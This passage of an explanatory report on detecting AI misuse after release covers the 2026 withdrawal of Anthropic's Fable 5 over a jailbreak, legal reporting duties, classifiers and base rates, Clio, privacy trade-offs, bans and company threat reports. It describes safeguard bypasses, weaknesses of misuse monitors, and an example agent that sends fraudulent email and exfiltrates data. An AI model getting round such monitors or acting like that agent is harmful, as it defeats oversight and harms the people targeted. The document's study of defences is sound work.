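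In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the safeguards were now robust enough. Classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic admitted that some flagged requests would be harmless. Vetted cyber defenders could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic also began keeping records of all use of these models for 30 days, to help detect attacks spread over many requests.

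Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test, and members of the public could together spend far longer searching. Anthropic thought that ruling out universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely. Its decision to release therefore relied on detection as well as prevention.

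#### Withdrawal and return

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries and foreign employees of American companies.

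Anthropic tested the method and argued that it added little risk, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tried could produce the one attack demonstration Fable 5 had written. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but marginal risk was the right thing to measure. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

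Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic's objection that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not lead to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But it is reasonable to pause a model while investigators find out whether a jailbreak is narrow. A ban based on nationality was a strange way to pause it, because an American could have used the same jailbreak. The episode also illustrates Collingridge's point that a technology is harder to control once it is widely used. Anthropic could switch the model off almost at once, but by then many people relied on it, some to defend computer systems.

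#### Was the feared capability real?

Two days after the launch of Fable 5, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview. The review separates two steps an attacker must complete, finding a flaw and building an exploit, which is the code that takes advantage of the flaw.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had considered the two models equal, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because many of their benchmarks were too easy to separate the two. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos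 Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations may have found more because they were searching harder. The maintainers of curl tried Mythos Preview on their software, which was heavily checked and had already been through several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity.

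Anthropic's forecast of the capability was therefore largely right. Its forecast of the harm is harder to judge, because the restriction changed what happened. In October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that an accidental release of the Mythos weights in April would have been more or less fine. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model he considered about as capable, had been available for more than a month with little visible effect. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed. By the end of the month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely held his view, but he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

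GLM-5.3 is an imperfect comparison because defenders had already spent months finding and fixing flaws, partly with Mythos Preview, by the time its weights came out. An attacker with the same ability in April would have had more unpatched software to target. The quiet first month after GLM-5.3's release could therefore mean that the forecast was exaggerated or that the defenders' head start worked.

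The pressure on defenders has since grown. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, write that the number of flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Defenders found and fixed many of these flaws, so the count does not measure harm. Hendrix and Faler also describe outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations, which suggest that hurried repairs are also causing failures.

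Restricting the model was a sensible choice given what Anthropic knew in April. If the danger had turned out to be imaginary, the company could have widened access within days, but it could never have recalled published weights. The case for releasing Fable 5 in June is weaker because it depended on safeguards that were only weeks old, although the company could still repair or withdraw them. Vetted access has continued alongside the public models, and in October Anthropic expanded it into a three-tier programme for security professionals.

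### Legal duties before and after release

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require some developers to assess risks before release and report serious incidents afterwards, but neither requires a staged release.

The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This covers more than deliberate harm. For example, an employer who used a tool for planning staff training to decide whom to dismiss might be misusing it in this sense without wishing anyone ill. The makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit, will have to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse and revise the assessment using data they collect after the product goes on sale. They will also have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These duties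 link forecasting most directly to monitoring after release. The EU has postponed their start from August 2026 to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate set of duties since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking their safeguards, reduce serious risks on a European scale, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them for breaches. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

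The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Signatories agree to model how a risk could lead to harm, estimate the risk, monitor the model after release and update the assessment with what they find. They must first report an incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days if it involves a death. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They must also look for other large-scale risks, but a developer could follow the code carefully and still give little thought to smaller-scale misuse, such as faking damage on a mug.

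California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessment of those risks. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

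SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most misuse does far less harm than that. Fake nudes would not normally be reportable, however many people they hurt. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview apparently would not be reportable either, because the law covers unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, and the forum members are reported only to have used the model.

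## Detecting misuse after release

A developer can report an incident or correct a forecast only if it finds out what people are doing with its product. Objective 6 of NIST's draft guidelines recommends that developers monitor for misuse, plan how to respond, and give the public and their own staff ways to report problems. It also recommends that developers protect outside researchers who look for weaknesses in good faith, and pay for useful findings.

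Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the work of the company's investigators into six stages. The table applies them to the photo editor.

| Stage | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices suspicious activity through software, staff or outsiders | A classifier flags an edit as a possible fake nude |
| Investigate | Works out what the user was doing and how | An investigator finds 40 similar edits of different women |
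| Attribute | Identifies who is responsible, where the evidence allows | One person appears to run this account and three others |
| Disrupt | Bans the accounts | All four accounts lose access |
| Strengthen | Improves classifiers, policies and other safeguards | Engineers retrain the classifier on edits it missed |
| Share | Informs governments, other companies or the public, when relevant | The developer warns other image services |

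### Flagging known kinds of misuse

Most detection starts with classifiers that run during the conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes using several at once, each for a particular kind of violation. Developers decide which classifiers to build largely by forecasting misuse. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets its model Claude operate a computer, tests suggested that the tool could help spammers, so the company prepared new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

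Detection is easiest when the material is already known. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from an uploaded image and compare it with the codes of known images of child sexual abuse. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for new material produced 2,018.

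Newer classifiers can use more than the text of a conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each word fragment. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless activity, the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages in a test, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. It slowed the main model's output by only 0.6%, but it needed an extra processor. The training examples came from automated red teaming and outside suppliers, so the catch rate for real offenders may be different.

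### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. The reason is the base rate, the share of all conversations or accounts that are in fact harmful. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a product each day and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

100 × 0.9 = 90 true alarms

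9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. If each alarm took five minutes to review, a day's alarms would take about 840 hours, or a full working day for 105 people.

NIST suggests detecting misuse in tiers, with a quick automated scan followed by human review. A developer can also put a slower, more careful automated check between the two. Suppose this second check sends reviewers 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

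| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first check | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both checks | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

Two reviewers could now handle the day's alarms, and the second check has lost only four or five harmful conversations.

This calculation assumes that a mistake by the first check does not make a mistake by the second more likely. That is optimistic if both are language models, because both may well wrongly flag a novelist's realistic murder plot. If the second check passed on 20% of the first check's false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 false alarms would remain, and only 4% of the alarms reaching reviewers would be correct.

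The result also depends on how common the misuse is. With ten harmful conversations a day instead of 100, the same two checks would leave about nine true alarms and 100 false ones. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that misuse is much rarer in practice than in research benchmarks. They therefore avoid F1, a popular accuracy score that changes with the share of harmful examples, and instead report how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging less than 10% of harmless conversations.

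The 5% limit that Alfano and colleagues used is still far too loose for a large service, because it would allow 500,000 false alarms a day in this example. A developer could set a lower limit, but the classifier would then catch less than 93.1% of the misuse, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

A catch rate is also hard to check in real use. In the example, the first classifier misses ten harmful conversations among almost ten million unflagged ones. Reviewers would have to read about a million unflagged conversations at random to expect to find one of the ten. Vadlamani and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty in auditing AI after release, because the correct answers may arrive late or never. Developers therefore have to rely partly on planted tests, and NIST recommends periodic red teaming of the detection systems.

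### Finding misuse that nobody listed

Classifiers are poorly suited to finding misuse that was not forecast, because developers usually train them on a specific set of harms. Staff could look for other harms by reading a random sample of conversations, but this would be slow and expose many people's private conversations. The main alternative is to have a language model describe the conversations and group similar ones.

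Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in five steps:

1. A language model describes each conversation briefly, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses these numbers to sort the conversations into groups.
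4. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary.
5. The system arranges the groups, of which there may be thousands, into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

Analysts can detect a harm that nobody specified in advance. With the photo editor, an analyst might find a large group of requests titled "Add small cracks and stains to pictures of new products". Thousands of these requests would suggest that people were making false refund claims.

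To test Clio, researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. The system put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but it doesn't show how much misuse Clio finds. Real offenders may disguise what they want, whereas the artificial conversations were written to fit set topics. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, analysing all ten million conversations in the earlier example would cost about $4,900 a day.

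#### Searching where the capability is new

Anthropic used Clio when it expected people to use Claude in ways it had not predicted. It ran Clio on conversations in which Claude had operated a computer, after releasing the computer-use tool in October 2024, and on conversations about American politics before that year's US elections. Anthropic's rules prohibited campaigning, and most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material.

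Narrowing the search in this way makes rare misuse much easier to find. Suppose 1% of a day's ten million conversations use a new feature, and 100 of those 100,000 conversations misuse it in an unforeseen way. A random sample of 100,000 from all the day's conversations would contain about one case of misuse. Analysing the 100,000 that use the feature would take the same amount of work and cover all 100 cases. The developer can do this without knowing what the misuse is, as long as it knows which capability is new.

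Even 100 cases might go unnoticed in a larger group of similar but harmless requests. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single example of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Clio also analyses only conversations, so it cannot show what a user intended or did afterwards. It is therefore best at finding frequent, moderate harms, such as the refund fraud, and most likely to miss users such as a lone person planning a biological attack.

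Clio can also reveal mistakes in existing classifiers. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with the share its classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had flagged some groups of explicit content too rarely. The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct for this comparison, so they would not have noticed errors that the model and the classifiers shared.

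#### Summarising whole accounts

Some misuse is visible only when many of a user's interactions are viewed together. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a "click farm" that generates fake clicks on advertisements. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method Anthropic introduced for such cases. A language model first condenses each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of word fragments long, into a summary of a few hundred. It then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from the same user, and writes a report on the overall pattern.

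The model receives a list of harms to look for and instructions to flag anything else plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. Each report cites specific interactions so that a human reviewer can check the originals. In Anthropic's own assessment, 96% of the summaries of single interactions were accurate enough to judge harm and 98% were complete enough. The company does not report what share of harmful accounts it found.

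The two methods help detect different kinds of offenders. If thousands of pupils each used the photo editor once for the same new kind of bullying, grouping conversations would be more likely to reveal it. An account-level summary would be better for detecting an extortionist who made many small, varied requests over several weeks. The developer needs both because it does not know in advance which kind of misuse it has overlooked.

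#### Groups with a privacy guarantee

To protect privacy, Clio's models leave out identifying details, the system discards groups that come from too few accounts, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. But these protections have no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) showed that private information can leak from summaries of this kind.

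Researchers at Google have built a version with such a guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the results. In its basic form, adding or removing a conversation can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of

e^ε

where ε is a number the researchers choose. A smaller ε gives more privacy. To enforce the limit, the system adds random noise to its counts and omits topics that too few conversations mention.

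The same limit restricts what the system can reveal about misuse. Suppose ε is 0.1, and a report has a 1% chance of mentioning some kind of misuse even if it never happened. If it happened in one conversation, that chance could rise to at most 1.1%. With ten such conversations the limit would be about 2.7%, because each one multiplies it by the same factor, and with 100 the guarantee would no longer prevent the report from mentioning the misuse. Differential privacy therefore lets a developer learn about common misuse but hides isolated cases by design.

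The guarantee does not seem to make the summaries much worse for studying ordinary use. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which extends the approach to image generation and editing, reports that evaluators preferred some of Urania's summaries to those from a method without the guarantee. *SHIP* (2026) develops the approach further. These results don't measure how well the systems find misuse. The guarantee would also prevent anyone from tracing a suspicious group back to the accounts behind it.

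Anthropic removes some of Clio's privacy protections when it searches for misuse. It keeps even small groups of conversations, skips the final privacy check, and can link the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see the results. The strongest privacy claims for systems like Clio therefore apply to research on how people use AI, and are much weaker when a company searches for misuse.

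### Connecting accounts and hearing from outsiders

After software flags possible misuse, investigators have to find out how far it extends. Anthropic compares suspicious accounts with normal patterns of use, checks its own records against industry reports and other outside data, and monitors social media and hacker forums. In one case, Clio grouped sexual role-play conversations from many accounts that used the same complicated prompt. Tamkin and colleagues write that Anthropic generally does not ban people for a single violation of its rule against explicit content. Anthropic removed these accounts because they were acting together, which nobody could have seen from one conversation.

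Outsiders may know about harm that leaves little trace in the developer's records. The person in a fake nude may never have used the photo editor that made it, so a reporting form that requires an account would exclude the person most likely to complain. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports as one of the two main parts of the company's system, alongside its own detection.

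NIST recommends asking app stores and other distributors to monitor for misuse and share what they find. Developers should promptly resolve concerns from the public and their own staff, and pass verified reports to incident databases and other developers in a standard format. Outside reports matter most for open-weight models, whose developers can still collect complaints and work with hosting sites to deal with versions modified for misuse.

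### Bans, restrictions and repairs

A developer can respond to misuse without banning the user. Anthropic can add instructions to a conversation to steer the model away from a harmful answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the model from answering at all. It can also warn the user, and in severe cases it closes the account. NIST advises developers to assign responsibility for these decisions in advance, prepare for plausible new kinds of misuse, and practise responding to urgent cases.

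A ban affects one offender, who may open another account. For a hosted product, repairing the safeguard usually matters more, especially if people have started to copy each other. However, a repair takes longer to build and test.

#### Speed

Some harms leave little time for review. Pramod and colleagues studied agents, which are models that act through tools such as email, and measured whether monitors raised the alarm at a useful moment. In one example, an agent decides to send a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt the task before there was any sign of harm, and an alarm at message 71 would be too late.

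Researchers tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 conversations, many of them simulated. The best kind judged the agent's actions instead of the content of messages. When a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, these monitors could usually distinguish the harmful conversations from the harmless ones. But every monitor was poor at raising the alarm after the agent's first harmful decision and before the task was complete. A test that counts an alarm at any point will therefore make a monitor look more useful than it is.

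Acting automatically saves time, but it makes false alarms more harmful. In the base-rate example, banning every account flagged by both checks would punish about 100 innocent people a day. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not automatically ban anyone based on Clio's groups alone. It makes sense to automate only responses that are easy to reverse, such as pausing a task, and to leave bans to people.

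#### Wrongful bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These figures do not measure misuse, because Anthropic also closes accounts for other reasons, such as registering from an unsupported location. In the first half of 2026, the company received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or 11% of those appealed. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the second half of 2024, a reversal rate of 4%.

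The number of wrongful bans is unknown. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all bans, but some people banned by mistake will not have appealed. If 11% of all bans were wrong, there would be 1.2 million wrongful bans. That is probably far too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and automated accounts presumably rarely do. A developer could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed.

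#### The burden on researchers

False alarms affect some users more than others. Someone who repairs security flaws asks many of the same questions as someone who exploits them, and Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged security-related programming as early as 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company agreed to tell people when Fable 5's safeguards had rejected a request or passed it to a weaker model. These notices give offenders some information about where the limits are, but without them a researcher might mistake the weaker model's answer for the best that Fable 5 could do.

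People who test safeguards for a living look even more like offenders. NIST recommends that developers publish a "safe harbor" policy, promising not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. It also suggests giving vetted researchers access to models with fewer safeguards. The safe harbor policy protects researchers only if the staff who enforce bans know about it, and it helps newcomers less if they have no institution to vouch for them.

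### How long to keep conversations

To notice a pattern that develops over weeks, a developer has to keep some data from each conversation. AI companies had agreed to delete prompts and answers immediately for many business customers, such as banks and hospitals. Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models when it introduced 30-day records with Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period" but did not explain why that should be 30 days.

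Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered a compromise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which software looks for patterns across a customer's interactions, while the content stays on the customer's own servers or in storage that only the customer can unlock. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the conversation, which customers can share if they want to appeal. Anthropic's version, which it planned to phase in from autumn 2026, also lets customers keep the monitoring records in their own cloud storage.

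These systems preserve much more privacy than a shared archive, but they are less suited to discovering kinds of misuse that no one has listed. An alert that gives only a category and a severity can't describe misuse outside the defined categories. If a new kind of fraud fitted none of them, staff could not read the conversations to understand it. The customer also has to investigate its own alerts, which works for a bank with a dishonest employee but not for a company that is committing the fraud itself. OpenAI therefore reserves the right to keep and review flagged content from particular customers when it needs to investigate a severe risk, after telling them in writing.

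People using ordinary consumer accounts have no such choice. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system does not cover free or personal ChatGPT plans. These users therefore get less privacy protection than large companies, even though they may be the ones discussing their health or marriage.

### The civil-liberties objection

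EFF (2025) objects that chat logs are among the most sensitive records people produce. Someone might ask, for example, how to get abortion pills, protect themselves at a protest or escape an abusive relationship. People who think a stranger may read their questions may stop asking them. Police and opponents in lawsuits also demand stored conversations, whatever the company's reason for keeping them. EFF is particularly concerned about orders that make a company search all its users' data, for example to find everyone who typed a certain phrase.

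One reply is that software does nearly all the monitoring. With both checks in the base-rate example, staff would read fewer than 200 of ten million conversations a day. But more than half of those would be innocent, or about 36,000 a year. These conversations would also tend to be about sensitive subjects, because those subjects trigger false alarms.

Privacy-preserving methods are a better reply to the privacy objection when the developer only wants to know what kinds of misuse exist. They don't answer the objection to enforcement, because a developer cannot ban an account without identifying it. Enforcement has to be defended on the grounds that other people's interests matter too. A pupil whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of them has a privacy interest at least as strong as that of the person who made it. This justifies looking for such images, but not keeping every user's conversations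 indefinitely in case they become useful.

People also disagree about when a company should contact the police. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai describes the public anger when OpenAI disclosed that human reviewers might refer threats against others to law enforcement. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). In The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), the civil-liberties lawyer Jennifer Granick predicts more lawsuits over what companies are responsible for reporting.

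EFF argues that the US Constitution requires the police to get a warrant before they can force a company to hand over chat logs. But a warrant requirement does little to limit what a company volunteers. Users depend largely on the company's own rules for that protection, which is a good reason for the company to publish those rules, along with the number of referrals it makes and how many turn out to be mistaken.

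EFF asks companies to keep less data within reach of the police and to make three promises: to fight bulk orders in court, to warn users before complying with a legal demand, and to publish how many demands they receive. Keeping less data would conflict with detection because it would make slow patterns of misuse harder to find. The promises would weaken detection very little. The main exception is advance warning, which could occasionally alert an offender during an investigation.

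## What detection has found, what it misses and how it corrects forecasts

Several AI companies now publish reports on the misuse they have caught. A forecaster can compare these reports with a list of threat profiles to see which entries were missing or wrong. The reports are much less useful for checking how often misuse happens.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The study excluded other accounts banned for cyber misuse in that period because they lacked enough detail to show which techniques the user had tried.

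They summarised each account's activity and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that security teams use to name attack techniques. They found 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broader categories. Most offenders wanted help with preparation, and 69% used the model to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for "lateral movement", which is moving from one computer to another inside a network the attacker has already entered.

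The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the offender, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. Conventional formulas multiply such factors, so one zero makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that working malware with no known victim would still get a meaningful score. The score measures how much an account should concern investigators and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

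The share of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

It could have contributed a lot. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk offenders are active in each half of the year. In the first half, the company catches 200 of the low-risk offenders and 100 of the others, so a third of those it catches are higher-risk. If it then improves its detection and catches 250 of the higher-risk offenders in the second half, their share becomes

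250 ÷ (200 + 250) ≈ 56%

If the offenders had not changed at all, Anthropic would have had to become two and a half times as good at catching higher-risk offenders to produce the whole rise. That is possible, but it would be a big improvement in six months.

Guru and colleagues also report that offenders' attempts to find user accounts inside a victim's system rose by 8.9%, while their requests to develop tools fell by 12%. This fits their view that offenders are doing riskier things. But the figures come from the same banned accounts, so a change in whom Anthropic catches could also explain them.

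### The missing catalogue entry

Security teams often judge attackers by their technical skill and the number of techniques they use. Neither was a good guide to risk in this study. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had one of 0.27 with the score, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The most dangerous offender was a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, whose espionage campaign it had reported in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and scored the maximum of 100. Yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk offenders and fewer than several low-risk ones. GTG-1002 differed in its scaffolding, which let the model carry out successive stages of the attack and choose the next step on its own. ATT&CK had entries for the individual steps but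 none for chaining them together autonomously.

A forecaster who built threat profiles from the catalogue could easily have made the same omission. The profiles would have listed familiar tasks and noted that the model could help with each, but not that the model could run the whole sequence. A classifier that looks for one technique at a time has a similar weakness.

GTG-1002 is only one case, and the researchers were trying to explain a campaign they already knew was serious. But later cases support their explanation. In its next threat report, Anthropic found the same way of working among every class of cyber offender it investigated, including criminals and a lone activist.

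### Seven areas of misuse

That report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September and covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table gives one example from each area, with Anthropic's attributions.

| Area | Example | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A group linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | It stole mailboxes and the software kit for a drone's vision system |
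| Influence operations | A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, apparently for paying clients | It published at least 8,913 articles, most with little sign of real readers |
| Surveillance | A consultant built a phone-monitoring platform for Mali's state intelligence service | The platform, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards, went into use |
| Scams and fraud | A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and passed off AI personas as people | At least 25,000 people talked to the personas in two weeks |
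| Biological misuse | Scientists in regions that Anthropic does not serve got help with research on viruses and toxins | Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm |
| Conventional weapons | A cell in Yemen developed guidance software for rockets and missiles | It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Distillation | Operators linked to Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude | They used some of them to help train Alibaba's own models |

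Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It is a normal research method, but Anthropic objects to companies covertly distilling its models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in calling this misuse. It also argues on safety grounds that the new model acquires Claude's abilities without its safeguards. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) notes that three US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of similar conduct in the same week.

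### Exploits and the rest of the operation

Anthropic argues that AI helps attackers more with the other stages of an attack than with writing exploits in large numbers, the danger commentators concentrate on. Most of the attacks it describes relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and AI mainly contributed labour. One criminal went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. People still tended to choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them.

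A model could therefore add considerable risk even if it never found a new flaw. A test of exploit writing would not measure how much the model helps attackers sort stolen data or run attacks on dozens of victims at once.

But exploits also appear in Anthropic's own cases. A group that included two Chinese undergraduates automated its search for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. A lone activist used a previously undocumented flaw to break into at least four websites. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports the first case Google had identified of a criminal using what it believed was an AI-assisted exploit for an unknown flaw.

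A bigger limitation is that none of Anthropic's cyber cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, which are its best at writing exploits. The cases therefore support the claim well for the models offenders were using, but provide little evidence about stronger ones. Anthropic credits the safeguards on Fable and Mythos for the lack of cases. That may be right, but Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about two months by the end of August, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

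### What Google and OpenAI found

Google's reports describe a similar trend. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described offenders becoming more productive at gathering information, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, the group was describing a move towards "industrial-scale application" of AI. The September edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", which fits what Anthropic reported the same month.

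Google has sources that Anthropic lacks. The September edition covers other companies' AI tools as well as Google's Gemini models. The May edition draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, which helps organisations after a break-in. Its investigators may find traces of an attack that used an open-weight model, which no AI company could have monitored. But they arrive after the harm, and often have to infer from the attacker's code whether the attacker used AI to write it.

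OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026), published in October, is much narrower. It covers two influence operations, a Russian group that ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and an Iranian group that placed almost 100 articles under false names. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, OpenAI rated their impact at 5 and 4 on a scale of 6, and they were the first campaigns it had reported as high-impact. Anthropic, by contrast, found that most of the propaganda it detected drew little or no genuine engagement.

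The Russian group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that in most cases OpenAI did not see the group creating campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. Anthropic similarly found that the organiser of a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic used Claude for office work, including drafting employment contracts and scoring staff.

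OpenAI had once expected propagandists to use GPT-3 to write long misleading articles. A threat profile based on that expectation would have omitted the group's office work, and a classifier trained to recognise propaganda would probably not flag a progress report or a job contract. Yet OpenAI learned a great deal from the progress reports about what the group was trying to do. The reports are weaker evidence of what it achieved, because people reporting to a superior have reason to exaggerate. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) considers it an open question whether such campaigns change public opinion.

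### What threat reports leave out

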